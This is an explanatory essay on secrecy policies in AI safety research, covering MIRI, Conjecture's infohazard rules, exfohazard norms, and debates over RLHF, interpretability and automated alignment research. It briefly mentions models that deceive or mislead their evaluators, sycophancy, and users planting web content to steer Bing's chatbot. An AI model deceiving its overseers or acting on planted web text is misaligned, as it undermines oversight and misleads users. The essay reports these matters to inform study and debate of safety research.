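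MIRI still showed signs of isolation. In 2019, two academic philosophers criticised its work on decision theory. The donor who had stopped giving thought the philosophers had mostly missed the point, but had shown convincingly that MIRI's researchers misunderstood some of the academic work they were attacking. The donor suspected that secrecy was making this worse. However, *The Journal of Philosophy*, a leading journal, accepted one of MIRI's decision theory papers that year.

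Secrecy also affects ordinary conversation. One community member advised a friend not to accept secrets lightly, because people who hold them find it too much effort to talk to outsiders without letting something slip, and can't give the true reasons for their beliefs. Buck Shlegeris, who worked on MIRI's secret research and handled much of its recruiting, warned in a public question session that there were many questions about it he couldn't answer.

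### Evan Hubinger's exception

The policy accommodated researchers who wanted to work openly. Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, joined MIRI in 2019 after an internship at OpenAI. He and MIRI agreed that his research would be public by default. He thought that making advanced AI safe would take an entire field working together, and he planned to keep collaborating with people at other institutions. He would still review his results for possible harm before publishing them.

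Soares supported the arrangement. He said a project should be made public without much bureaucracy if everyone involved thought it obviously should be. He wanted the policy to help researchers who felt uneasy about publishing, by giving them time to decide and making it socially acceptable to say no. But he warned that machine learning researchers are so used to publishing that many would call their work obviously safe when the evidence didn't justify it.

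This exception gives every member of a project a veto over its quick release. A rule like this stops many good projects when the reviewers are independent. But colleagues who chose the same project will tend to agree about it, so far more projects would pass, including some that they are all wrong about. Someone like Hubinger, who works alone on a public research agenda, would be relying on his own judgement and any advice he chose to seek.

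### Judging research that nobody can read

The donor who stopped giving to MIRI described a dilemma. Donors who support any group that claims to have important secrets will give some of their money to groups that have found nothing, or that enjoy believing they have exciting secrets. But refusing to support such groups gives researchers a reason to reveal dangerous results in order to get paid. Donors can't tell a productive secret group from an unproductive one by how much it publishes, because both publish the same amount.

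Kosoy thought donors could still judge an organisation by what it publishes. They would treat the secret work as overhead and ask whether the public work alone was worth the whole cost. This protects donors from paying for nothing, but the more work a group has good reason to keep secret, the more this method penalises it. It suited MIRI badly, because MIRI said its public work did not represent its research as a whole.

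The policy also weakened an existing check on MIRI's progress. Scott Garrabrant, who led MIRI's older theoretical research, had publicly predicted how much progress it would make in 2018 in each of five categories. By his own assessment, the published work fell short of his prediction in three and matched it in two. MIRI said that more of the research had stayed private than he expected, and that the scores weren't a good guide to its overall progress. MIRI made no predictions for 2019 because it was too hard to know what it would disclose.

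The remaining evidence was MIRI's own account of its progress. The same donor gave such accounts little weight, reasoning that organisations differ more in how boldly they describe themselves than in how well they do. But an unflattering account deserves more trust, particularly when the organisation is asking for money. During its 2019 fundraiser, MIRI quoted Soares as saying that progress had been slower than expected and that he was disappointed to have spent so much of the time clearing up his own confusions. He seems to have been candid about this, but he also expected exciting results "reasonably soon", and that prediction seems to have been wrong.

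Someone who could read the research might have agreed with him or been less optimistic. One of MIRI's defenders wrote around that time that, without these yearly reports, he would worry about finding out five years later that MIRI had gradually realised its research was doomed. MIRI gave up on the project about a year later.

The donor also suggested that major funders could read the secret work and vouch for it to everyone else. This would be better than relying on MIRI's word, if the readers were competent and had no stake in the answer. But MIRI would naturally show its secrets to people it trusted, many of whom would already share its view of AI and might repeat its mistakes. A reader from another school of alignment research would test the work better, but would be more likely to dismiss a good but unfamiliar idea.

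### "Largely failed"

In December 2020 MIRI announced that the project Soares had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Soares didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was very hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. They stopped partly because the work was going too slowly, given how soon they thought artificial general intelligence might arrive. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue the project.

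Secrecy could have contributed to the failure. An outside mathematician might have found a flaw in the theory, or an outside engineer a better way to build the software. Soares had also predicted that the policy would make MIRI's research significantly faster, which seems to have been wrong, since slowness was one of the reasons for giving up. But the research might have gone even more slowly if everyone had been writing papers and worrying about what was safe to think, and no similar group was doing the same work in public for comparison.

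The project was also likely to fail under any policy. About 20 people, many of them working on other things, were looking for an alternative to the method modern machine learning depends on. As an example with invented figures, suppose that such a project succeeds 15 percent of the time if secrecy helps and 5 percent if it hurts, and that an outsider starts out thinking the two equally likely. The project's failure would then lower the outsider's confidence that secrecy helps only from 50 to 47 percent.

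The policy was also meant to prevent harm, and it could have done so even though the research failed. A theory that doesn't solve alignment may still contain an idea that makes AI systems more capable. A method MIRI couldn't get to work would probably have been of little use to anyone else, but a large company, with more engineers and computing power, might have made part of it work. Outsiders can't check whether the policy prevented harm without seeing what MIRI withheld, and even then they would have to guess what other people would have done with it.

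The time-stamped archives that some have recommended to AI labs would help a little. If another group later published an idea that made models much more capable, an auditor could check whether MIRI's files already contained it and how long MIRI had withheld it. A match would be good evidence that the policy had delayed something dangerous, while finding no matches after many years would suggest that there had been little to hide. MIRI doesn't appear to have arranged such an audit.

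### From secret research to public campaigning

MIRI kept the policy after the project failed. In the same December 2020 update, it said that most of its other research was also nondisclosed by default. Over the next two years, it supported its old projects on a smaller scale while it looked for better ones.

In early 2024 MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained that MIRI had changed its strategy the year before. It now thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and it wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Policy work and public communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI's position was now close to Tom's, that gaining time matters most.

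As of 2026, MIRI doesn't seem to have announced a formal end to the nondisclosure policy. After the change of strategy, a member of its communications staff wrote that "we were/are keeping our work secret on purpose", which leaves open whether the rule still applied. The policy matters less than it did, because MIRI now campaigns for an international halt and wants as many people as possible to hear its main arguments.

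Soares's reasoning now gives less support to keeping the 2017 project's unpublished results secret. He had argued that new foundations are less likely to speed up capabilities if artificial general intelligence is close, and in a poll in autumn 2023, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until it arrives. Publishing the old work might also let others find out which of his three explanations for the failure was right. Someone would first have to write it up, though, and MIRI's staff had been reluctant to spend time on that even when research was their main job. The donor who reviewed MIRI knew of a result it had withheld as far back as 2010, and wondered whether anyone there still remembered it.

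## How does an infohazard coordinator or committee work?

When Soares announced MIRI's secrecy in 2018, he didn't say who could release a result. In July 2022, Conjecture, a London AI alignment company, published rules on who could release its own research. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) requires one person, the *infohazard coordinator*, to know about every secret project, and a group of trusted outsiders to approve before a secret or private project becomes public. Conjecture appears never to have appointed the outsiders.

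### Secret, private and public

The policy covers only information that could speed up progress towards artificial general intelligence. It explicitly excludes information that would merely embarrass Conjecture, unlike the reviews that former employees describe at larger companies. Conjecture gave five examples of information that staff should presume to be hazardous. Three are code that trains neural networks faster, a new technique for doing so, and a new theory that leads to such techniques. The other two are the fact that Conjecture uses a particular published technique to speed up training and the fact that it is interested in doing so, because revealing either would draw attention to the technique.

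Every project has one of three levels.

- *Secret* information goes only to named individuals, who may include people outside the company.
- *Private* information goes to named groups, such as everyone at Conjecture or another safety organisation. Conjecture advises staff to use this level sparingly, because the boundaries of a group are often vague.
- *Public* information can go to anyone, though staff should still use some discretion.

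Where possible, Conjecture assigns a single secrecy level to a whole project, since people find it easier to keep track of one secret than a hundred. As a result, its staff hide some harmless findings along with the dangerous ones.

Each secret or private project has an *access document*, which lists who knows about it and which details they may share more widely. Everyone who knows a secret must agree before anyone lists a detail as shareable. Other colleagues may learn that someone has a secret project, but nothing more about it.

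The coordinator has access to every secret and private project. Conjecture gave this job to its chief executive, Connor Leahy, partly so that whoever runs the company knows all of its research. When a project starts, he and the project's leader discuss what it covers, what people have already written down, who knows about it and who should know. They then choose its level of secrecy. Anyone can ask to start a project as a secret, and Leahy has to justify a refusal. New projects that could "conceivably lead to capabilities progress" should be secret by default.

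Sharing a project more widely takes much more agreement than hiding it. To move it from secret to private, every member of the project and the coordinator must agree. To move it from private to public, every member must agree again, and a "strong majority" of the trusted outsiders must approve. Conjecture didn't define "strong majority".

Conjecture's staff sign nondisclosure agreements, and anyone who leaks deliberately loses their job. The company promises to treat honest mistakes more gently. Leahy decides whether a leak was deliberate, unless he is accused, when his co-founder Gabriel Alfour decides.

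### How many people can keep a secret

Conjecture hides projects from its own employees because it believes that trust doesn't scale and that secrets shared with the whole company will leak. It reasons that if each of 30 people independently keeps all the company's secrets with probability p, all 30 do so with probability p^30. That is 74 percent if p is 99 percent, 21 percent if p is 95 percent, and 4 percent if p is 90 percent.

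That conclusion depends on which figure is right, and Conjecture gives no evidence for any of them. At 99 percent, the secrets would probably be kept. The calculation also gives every leak equal weight. A remark to a partner who soon forgets it counts as much as a file sent to a rival lab, although only the file is likely to help anyone build a stronger model.

Dividing people into small teams reduces how much information leaks, but it doesn't make leaks rarer. Suppose the 30 employees form six teams of five, each team has its own secret, and each person is 95 percent reliable. Each team has a 77 percent chance of keeping its secret. The chance that all six secrets stay safe is still 21 percent, because it depends on all 30 people. But if anyone who leaks gives away everything they know, an average of 1.4 secrets leak, compared with 4.7 when everyone knows all six. These figures leave out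 the coordinator, who knows all six secrets and could do the most damage by being careless.

A person's reliability can also change. Conjecture expected secrecy to take an emotional toll, especially on young employees, many of them immigrants, whose friends were mostly colleagues. It thought stressed or isolated people were more likely to leak, so it considered giving people some open work alongside their secret projects, and two staff members volunteered as confidants. It also didn't want knowing secrets to confer status, so a junior engineer might know things a senior one didn't.

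### The reading method under these rules

Suppose Ruth leads a team of five, including Tom, at a company with Conjecture's policy. They begin with an open interpretability project, then notice that their readings also show which parts of the training computation a developer can skip.

Conjecture's list of presumed hazards includes new techniques for training networks faster, so Tom proposes making the project secret. Ruth and the coordinator agree. The team moves its files to a restricted folder and opens an access document listing its five members and the coordinator. Ruth would like to warn other safety groups if the readings suggest that a particular model is deceptive. If all six people agree, they can add such findings to the list of details they may share, while keeping the method secret.

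Next, Ruth wants an auditor at another organisation to use the method. She tells the team, and Tom objects. His objection doesn't block the auditor, because the coordinator makes the final decision on who joins a secret. If the two organisations then work on the project together, the other organisation's coordinator also gains access. But Tom can stop Ruth from sharing the method widely, because it can't become private or public without his agreement.

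The result therefore depends heavily on who is on the project. If Ruth had recruited only people who shared her threat model, the team would approve publication easily, and only the outsiders would be likely to object. With Tom on the team, the outsiders' opinion might never matter.

The policy doesn't stop Conjecture from training its own models with the method. The rule against revealing that the company uses a faster training technique even allows for internal use. Conjecture separately said it wouldn't build models beyond the state of the art for its products, and Tom would have to rely on that promise.

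### The missing outsiders

An outside panel could correct a weakness of company review because its members could disagree with the chief executive without losing their jobs or shares. In 2022 Conjecture said it was considering people such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, Evan Hubinger, and the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and John Wentworth for its panel. It was still contacting candidates and promised to list them once they confirmed.

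In August 2026 a copy of the policy on Conjecture's website still carried that promise, with no confirmed members. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), an edited version of the rules, omits the four names but keeps the requirement for outside approval and a reference to a list of "Trusted Sources" that is no longer there. A panel may have met privately, but Conjecture doesn't appear to have said so. If there was no panel, nobody could have satisfied the written rule for making a private project public, so the company must have left such projects private, asked people informally or ignored the rule.

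The four candidates had all given feedback on the policy and worked in the same small field, so they might have shared some of the staff's mistakes. Consulting them would also have risked a leak. If six people know the reading method and each has a 95 percent chance of keeping it secret, the chance of a leak is 26 percent. Telling five outsiders raises it to 43 percent. If the outsiders then decide that the method is too dangerous to publish, the company has to rely on five more people to keep it secret.

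### Slow answers and a lonely coordinator

A commenter from Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, called Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* thoughtful but found parts of it worrying. The commenter objected to requiring everyone's consent, because an organisation that needs to move fast can't decide by consensus. They suggested instead that one person own the decision, with a set number of colleagues able to overrule it. Involving outsiders would slow decisions further, from days to months, so the commenter wanted them to agree in advance to vote within a fixed time.

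The coordinator could also cause delays, since several teams need one busy executive's approval before they can talk to the people they want to consult. The commenter imagined a project finishing two months late because nobody could get permission to consult the right colleagues. The table compares the commenter's suggested deadlines with Conjecture's rules.

| Request | Whose agreement Conjecture requires | Suggested deadline |
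|---|---|---|
| Tell someone about a private project | Nobody's, if the person's group is on the access list | Same day, ideally within three hours |
| Add someone to a secret project | The members', or the coordinator's ruling if one objects; the coordinator can also veto | Two days |
| Move a project from secret to private | Every member's and the coordinator's | Coordinator's opinion in five working days; if favourable, a plan for the move within two weeks of the request |
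| Move a project from private to public | Every member's and a strong majority of the outsiders' | About a month for the outsiders |

Deadlines would help with neglect, which is probably the most common cause of delay. They would help less with hard cases, because a coordinator who is short of time can always say no. The commenter also didn't say what should happen when an outsider misses the deadline. If silence counts as refusal, good projects would still be delayed, but if it counts as consent, a dangerous project could become public because the outsider was away.

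Another reader noticed that a secret becomes harder to release as more people learn it, because each of them gains a veto. By Conjecture's own arithmetic, if 30 people know a secret and each has a 95 percent chance of agreeing to relax the secrecy, all of them will agree only 21 percent of the time. The secrets that most of the company knows are therefore the hardest to release, even though they are the least secure. The reader wanted the number of required approvals to rise more slowly than the number of people who know the secret.

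The Lightcone commenter also worried that Leahy alone would know everything. He would have to plan the company's strategy with no one he could discuss all of it with, so the commenter suggested giving a second person full access. This would make a leak only slightly more likely, since two people who are each 95 percent reliable have about a 90 percent chance of both keeping quiet.

Critics of Conjecture argued in 2023 that staff who don't know what other teams are doing can't judge whether the company as a whole is making AI more dangerous, and so can't tell its chief executive when he is wrong. The critics weren't sure how serious this problem was, because they didn't know how much of Conjecture's work was secret. Conjecture also asked staff to discuss secret and private projects aloud rather than in writing where possible. This prevents some leaks but leaves fewer records for anyone who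 later audits the coordinator's decisions.

### Who decides, but by what standard?

One reader who wanted guidance on infohazards complained that Conjecture had described a process rather than a standard. Apart from the five examples, the policy offers little help in deciding whether an idea is hazardous, or why, so project leaders and the coordinator have to use their own judgement.

This gap is serious for research whose value is disputed. The policy makes it easy to recognise that the reading method could speed up training, but Ruth and Tom never disputed that. Like the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's criteria, it sets no rate for trading lost months against deceptive models caught. As coordinator, Ruth would look for a way to release the method and Tom would look for a way to contain it, and the policy would allow either.

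Conjecture's advice on small risks is also hard to apply. By default, it keeps secret anything that could conceivably help capabilities. In an example for employees, however, Conjecture says that someone can openly discuss an idea that would help alignment and has a very small chance of improving capabilities, because a policy has to be practical. It adds that the person should treat the idea as hazardous if there is any doubt, so employees must decide for themselves when a risk is small enough to ignore.

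A written standard might not have solved this, because even a precise threshold would depend on estimates that nobody can check, and publishing it with real examples could reveal what Conjecture considers promising. Conjecture could at least have asked the coordinator to record, for each decision, the benefit he expected, the delay he feared and how he weighed them. A successor or an outside reviewer could then see whether a refusal came from a doubtful estimate or from a threat model they didn't share.

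### What became of the policy

Four months later, Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) reported in *Conjecture*, a review of the company's first eight months, that the policy was binding on all employees. They had hoped other organisations would adopt something similar. Many people had expressed support, but no organisation had publicly committed to such a policy, and they knew of only one that had done so privately. Meanwhile, other developers kept releasing more capable models.

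Leahy and colleagues didn't say whether the policy had prevented any leaks or slowed any research. They admitted that most of the company's work hadn't made meaningful progress on alignment, and that it had spent too long polishing papers. They promised to publish faster and release more imperfect work, except where the infohazard policy applied.

Conjecture then began building products and moved from interpretability to *cognitive emulation*, an attempt to build AI systems that reason in limited, humanlike steps. Several interpretability researchers left. Conjecture withheld details of the new plan under its infohazard policy, and readers who asked for a concrete research path couldn't get one. The 2023 critics thought the plan looked extremely difficult and suggested showing the sensitive parts to a few trusted researchers. The panel proposed a year earlier would have been well suited to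 review them.

Conjecture planned to discuss the policy with all its staff every quarter, but it doesn't appear to have published any conclusions. One reader asked for an update after six months, but acknowledged that an honest update might itself leak something. In one passage, the edited version of the policy gives job titles where the original named Leahy and his three successors, but a later passage still names them, so someone at Conjecture revised the text, though not thoroughly. The revision doesn't show whether employees still follow the policy.

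### Other groups' rules

In *Orthogonal*, the 2023 announcement of a small theoretical alignment group, Leake called Conjecture's policy a sensible precedent for sharing information internally. By default, the group would share information externally in unlisted posts, which don't appear in a site's public listings. In another version of the announcement, Leake wrote "locked posts" instead. The difference matters if anyone with the link can open an unlisted post, because one forwarded message could then spread it.

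Timaeus, which launched in October 2023, uses mathematics to study how structure forms inside neural networks during training. In *Announcing Timaeus*, the group acknowledged that its research could speed up capabilities and promised that, by the end of its current research sprint, it would have "institutional forms" to deal with this, but didn't specify them. When a reader asked about publication, a member replied that Timaeus did not publish by default and would decide project by project, but that its current priorities posed no significant risk. Timaeus later listed outreach to the labs that build the largest models as part of its work. Those labs could use its safety findings, but could also take full advantage of any capability gains.

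Anthropic has a formal procedure for difficult cases too. An employee told a LessWrong reader in 2023 that the company considers no area of research, including interpretability, automatically safe to publish, and weighs each release separately. The employee thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what Anthropic regards as safe, so outsiders don't know who runs the procedure or how often it stops a paper. In 2025 and 2026, no safety group appears to have published anything as detailed as Conjecture's rules.

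Leake (2024), in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, went much further than Orthogonal's announcement. She wanted researchers to share nearly all AI findings, including interpretability, only with trusted colleagues. She expected published work to help people trying to build any superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) more than those trying to build a safe one, because the first group is much larger. A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* argued from the same imbalance that publishing would do most for safety's relative progress, since so few people work on interpretability and so many on capabilities.

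If safety has to be ready before capabilities reach a dangerous level, a paper's net effect depends on how much it speeds up each in proportion to the work remaining, not on how many people work on each. A paper that saves every safety team a tenth of its remaining work and every capabilities team a hundredth helps safety more. The reading method would be a closer case because it makes training a fifth cheaper.

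Leake admitted that no infrastructure existed for sharing such research privately, and advised people to keep it to themselves. *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* instead proposes a network across organisations whose members share freely with one another and promise not to use what they learn to advance capabilities. Conjecture similarly hoped its policy would let two organisations with the same rules talk more openly. But someone would still have to choose the network's members, and Ruth would gain little from a network that admitted only Tom's allies.

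### Respecting someone else's threat model

People can also agree on a norm without appointing a coordinator or committee. The LessWrong essay *Don't share information exfohazardous on others' AI risk* proposes that researchers not spread information that is hazardous under someone else's threat model, even if they think that model is wrong. An *exfohazard* is an infohazard that doesn't harm the person who learns it but becomes dangerous if it spreads widely.

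Researchers have very different threat models, and one that most people find absurd may be roughly right. If everyone feels free to repeat whatever looks harmless on their own model, the people with the correct model may share their findings with a sceptical listener, who then spreads something truly dangerous. Or they may foresee this and talk only to people who already agree with them. To avoid both outcomes, the author wants listeners to respect the speaker's fears, so that people with opposing views can talk safely.

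Taken literally, the norm would let anyone forbid discussion of any subject. The essay gives the example of a stranger who declares that birds are an exfohazard and that nobody must mention them. It therefore applies the norm only to things people know solely because other alignment researchers told them. People may still discuss what they already knew or later discovered themselves. With this exception, telling someone a secret makes them no more likely to spread it than if they had never heard it.

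A critic replied that the norm gave every worried person a veto. If Alice describes her own research and Bob, who has nothing to do with it, considers it hazardous, the critic argued, the listener should be able to consider Bob's concern and still decide to talk. Some people think almost everything about AI is hazardous, so the norm would silence nearly everyone. If each of 20 researchers independently approved a beneficial method 84 percent of the time, as the single reviewer in the earlier model did, all 20 would approve it only 3 percent of the time.

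The author replied that this wasn't the intended rule and accepted that the wording was unclear. Under the intended rule, only the fears of the person who shared the information count, so Alice can oblige the listener to keep quiet but Bob can't. In the clearer version, someone who learns a fact from a person who thinks it hazardous must keep quiet until they would have learned it anyway. The critic accepted this, but thought it followed from a more general rule against repeating what someone tells you if they wouldn't want you to.

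Whether the reading method can be published depends on who discovers it first. If Tom discovers it and tells Ruth, she must stay silent, even though she thinks publication would reduce the risk of catastrophe. If she would have discovered it herself eight months later, she may publish then. But if Ruth discovers it first and tells Tom, she can publish the next day over his objections. The norm makes it safer for Tom to talk to her, but it doesn't solve the unilateralist's curse, because an optimistic discoverer can still act alone.

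Ruth would also find it hard to follow the norm exactly, because she can't know when she would have made the discovery without Tom. The author concedes that what she heard might steer her research without her noticing, so that she later believes she found the method independently. She might also use the method in her own work without telling anyone, which the norm doesn't forbid.

Another commenter pointed out that if a secret is sensitive only according to one person's model, listeners who reject that model may feel entitled to ignore the request to keep it. If they believe the fate of the world is at stake, some may think they have a duty to ignore it. Conjecture can dismiss an employee who reasons this way. With other organisations, it relied mostly on the threat of a ruined reputation, which it thought was enough while the field was small.

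## Did review settle the best-known disputes about safety research?

The best-known disputes are about training models on human feedback, publishing interpretability research, and using AI systems to do alignment research. Researchers did all three and published the results. It is often unclear whether anyone with the power to refuse the work first asked if it would do net harm.

### Training models on human feedback

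In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI systems on people's judgements, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person watches two short clips of a system's behaviour and picks the better one. A separate model learns to predict these choices, and its predictions become the score that the system learns to increase. With about 900 choices, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to specify in code.

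Christiano thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people rate a model's actions and train it to do what they rate highly. He expected simple versions to have problems, because people can't always judge an action's consequences, but he wanted to get a basic version working first and then improve it. Most machine-learning researchers he had spoken to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations.

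Christiano's manager, Dario Amodei, could have turned the project down, but instead persuaded him to use real human judgements from the start rather than simulated ones, because the result would be more convincing. By 2019 a larger team had applied the method to language models, and some members later worked on using it in OpenAI's products. Christiano's history of the project mentions no review of whether it might do net harm. Colleagues may have discussed this informally, but as far as outsiders can tell, the people who wanted to do the research also decided that it should go ahead.

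### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

One funder did review OpenAI as a whole. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a grant of $30 million over three years. When OpenAI asked about money for safety research, Open Philanthropy proposed general support, which OpenAI could spend on any of its work. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would also join OpenAI's board and help oversee its safety and governance work.

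Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI rather than from the money. It reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. It therefore wanted to be closely involved.

In its published reasoning, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that OpenAI spent most of its effort on advancing the state of the art. It also described an earlier disagreement over whether to distribute AI widely or keep some breakthroughs secure. But it didn't discuss whether the grant might lead to dangerous systems sooner, and it didn't mention RLHF. Open Philanthropy said it would be prohibitively difficult to communicate its full thinking about the grant's size, so its staff may have considered the danger privately.

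The reviewers were also close to the applicant. Open Philanthropy consulted safety organisations and AI labs, but it relied largely on its technical advisers to judge that OpenAI and DeepMind were the most suitable partners. Two of those advisers, Amodei and Christiano, worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties, but disclosure doesn't make advisers more likely to notice a mistake they share with the people they advise.

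A refusal probably wouldn't have stopped RLHF, because OpenAI had other large sources of money. But OpenAI would have lost a supporter, and Karnofsky would have had less influence over the company. Open Philanthropy planned to ask at the end of the three years whether OpenAI appeared to be "a significant positive force" for reducing risk. Reviewers should ask that question about research that might either reduce or increase risk, but OpenAI would have spent the money by then.

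*What just happened?*, an essay critical of the AI safety community, argues that the community's members were too afraid to criticise powerful people publicly, and so gave leaders such as Sam Altman the benefit of the doubt for years. If that is right, public criticism from outsiders was also a weak check on decisions made inside OpenAI and its funders.

### What RLHF did to AI progress

OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users two months later, and they couldn't recall a consumer internet app that had grown faster. By 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic were also using RLHF to train their leading models, GPT-4 and Claude.

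Christiano defended his research in early 2023, and one critic replied at length. The critic thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released in 2020. The critic also thought RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling chatbots, and that ChatGPT had attracted about $10 billion of extra investment in AI.

Christiano answered that OpenAI could have achieved a very similar effect by training the model to imitate good conversations. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. The critic thought that good example conversations would be much harder to produce and that imitation would give developers less control over controversial answers, the biggest problem with earlier chatbots.

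Microsoft's Bing chatbot soon seemed to offer a test. It behaved so badly that the critic considered it commercially unviable, and another reader guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. But other readers blamed poor training, or pointed out that users were planting material on the web for the chatbot to find.

The argument became more productive when Christiano and the critic put numbers on the effect. The critic had been comparing the $10 billion with total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion, which made it an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano said he could probably accept that estimate. He guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought artificial general intelligence forward by one to four weeks. The critic guessed eight to 16 weeks, partly because the release had drawn Google and Microsoft into a race.

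The critic attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which implies that eight weeks or more may have been lost. Christiano guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had lost only a few days. If Tom counts 0.5 percentage points of catastrophe risk for each lost month, as before, three days would add 0.05 points and eight weeks would add 0.9. At Ruth's 0.1 points a month, they would add 0.01 and 0.2. The two estimates of lost time differ by a factor of almost 19, while Ruth's and Tom's estimates of the risk per month differ by a factor of five. Much of this dispute is therefore about how much time was lost, which people could in principle estimate better, though a reviewer in 2017 would have had to foresee ChatGPT five years ahead.

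A reviewer would also have struggled to predict the benefit. Christiano had hoped to build on RLHF with methods in which AI systems help people judge difficult answers, for example by debating each other. He later said that models would need to be about 100 times larger than he had expected before this worked well. He considered this the best argument against the value of his research, because the team could have worked on something else until others developed RLHF.

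Christiano's defence relied partly on the claim that someone would have developed RLHF anyway. The critic recalled RLHF researchers arguing earlier that the work might well not happen without them. Christiano replied that he had always expected others to do it eventually, and that the value was in doing it sooner. His position is consistent, but if others would soon have done the same work, both the harm and the benefit of starting early were small.

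Apart from speed, Ruth might worry that RLHF teaches models to look good to human judges, which hides the failures researchers need to study. Christiano thought RLHF made such failures easier to study, because researchers could use it to produce realistic examples of models misleading their evaluators. Developers could still train models without it for comparison. He considered it a completely open question how likely deceptive models were to emerge despite simple countermeasures, so a reviewer couldn't have looked up the answer.

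### Publishing interpretability research

Researchers debated interpretability in public, but nobody in the debate could enforce a conclusion. In 2023 Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, two safety researchers, asked several colleagues whether to publish interpretability research and received very different replies.

- Richard Ngo thought it straightforwardly good to publish almost all of it, and considered the worry about capabilities a very low priority.
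- Neel Nanda wanted a large field that included academics, which meant accepting some help to capabilities. He thought researchers should still ask whether a result would directly help someone build stronger models without adding to anyone's understanding.
- Stephen Casper pointed out that techniques for making models easier to interpret often make them less capable, which could be an extra reason to publish them.
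- Lucius Bushnaq feared what would happen if the field succeeded. He thought that detecting deception might require understanding a language model well enough to write one by hand, and that anyone who understood that much could probably build far better models. He wanted researchers to establish confidentiality agreements before they needed them.
- Nate Soares would have liked a large community that shared its work internally, kept it from everyone else and promised not to use it to advance capabilities.

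Hobbhahn and Chan concluded that there was no general answer. They suspected that interpretability would help capabilities roughly in proportion to how much it helped safety, so the lack of harm so far might only mean that interpretability didn't work very well yet. They also expected a few publications to account for most of the effect, so publishing five minor results without harm doesn't show that publishing a major one will be safe.

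Hobbhahn and Chan advised showing risky work to a few trusted people first, but nobody had to do so. Independent researchers could post whatever they liked, and outsiders can't tell which interpretability papers companies stopped or delayed in review. The closed community that Soares described doesn't seem to have formed.

Open publication remained common. *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability* has Nanda, Casper and Bushnaq among its authors, who come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities. Bushnaq may still have held his view when he took part, because a list of unsolved problems is far from the breakthrough he feared. The paper is also little evidence of what the same organisations chose not to publish.

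Published interpretability work has influenced attempts to build more capable models. The clearest early example is H3, a language model architecture from December 2022. In an ordinary language model, attention compares every word with every other, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. With H3, doubling a text from 1,000 to 2,000 words multiplies the computation by only about 2.2. H3's developers drew on Anthropic's research into induction heads, parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what came next. The developers of Hyena, a successor to H3, also cited this research.

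Chan didn't think H3 should change people's minds much. He said in 2023 that several researchers had credited interpretability with improvements in capabilities, but that as far as he knew, none of those improvements had contributed to a state-of-the-art model. Another commenter answered that interpretability had produced just as few improvements in alignment, and had inspired many more papers on capabilities than on alignment. This commenter expected each new insight to help capabilities more than alignment, because capabilities are easier to improve.

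A third commenter questioned that last step. If capabilities are easier to improve because there are many ways to do it, one more way may add almost nothing, while alignment may have so few workable approaches that a new one is worth a great deal. This is a good reply, but nobody in the exchange had data on how many approaches either field has.

Broader evidence suggests that understanding models helps people improve them. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits sustained study of attention mechanisms with "numerous fundamental improvements". For example, researchers found that models direct a lot of attention to certain words that carry little meaning, known as attention sinks. But the essay counts informal analysis by people trying to improve models as interpretability research, so these improvements don't show that safety teams' papers also helped improve models.

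The effect of published interpretability research on the strongest models remains unknown because AI companies keep many details of their training and architecture secret. A developer could use an idea from a paper without anyone outside finding out. People who know the same papers also disagree about them. One researcher told Nanda that Anthropic's published work on how language models compute was great but that publishing it had probably been quite harmful. Nanda thought the same work could do enormous good by drawing talented people into the field.

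### Automating alignment research

In 2026 several teams at Anthropic and its fellowship programme used AI systems to run alignment experiments with little human help. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presented an agent that retrains models to reduce failures such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The researchers released the agent's code for anyone to use.

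The next month, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) described a harder task. Nine copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 had to find ways to train a strong model using only guidance from a much weaker one. People may one day have to guide AI systems smarter than themselves in a similar way. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as it could. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days. The nine copies reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. But when Anthropic tried their best method on Claude Sonnet 4, one of its commercial models, it found no statistically significant improvement.

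*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August paper by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, extended the approach to ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. Five agents worked on each failure. They read earlier research, proposed a training method and tried it on a small model for about half an hour. They then saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours in total. For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen.

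The agents' best methods also beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures the researchers made proposals for. The agents had an advantage, since they could revise their methods after seeing the scores and the researchers couldn't. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score on average, compared with 20 percent for six human proposals. But Claude's best method did only 20 percent better than the best human one.

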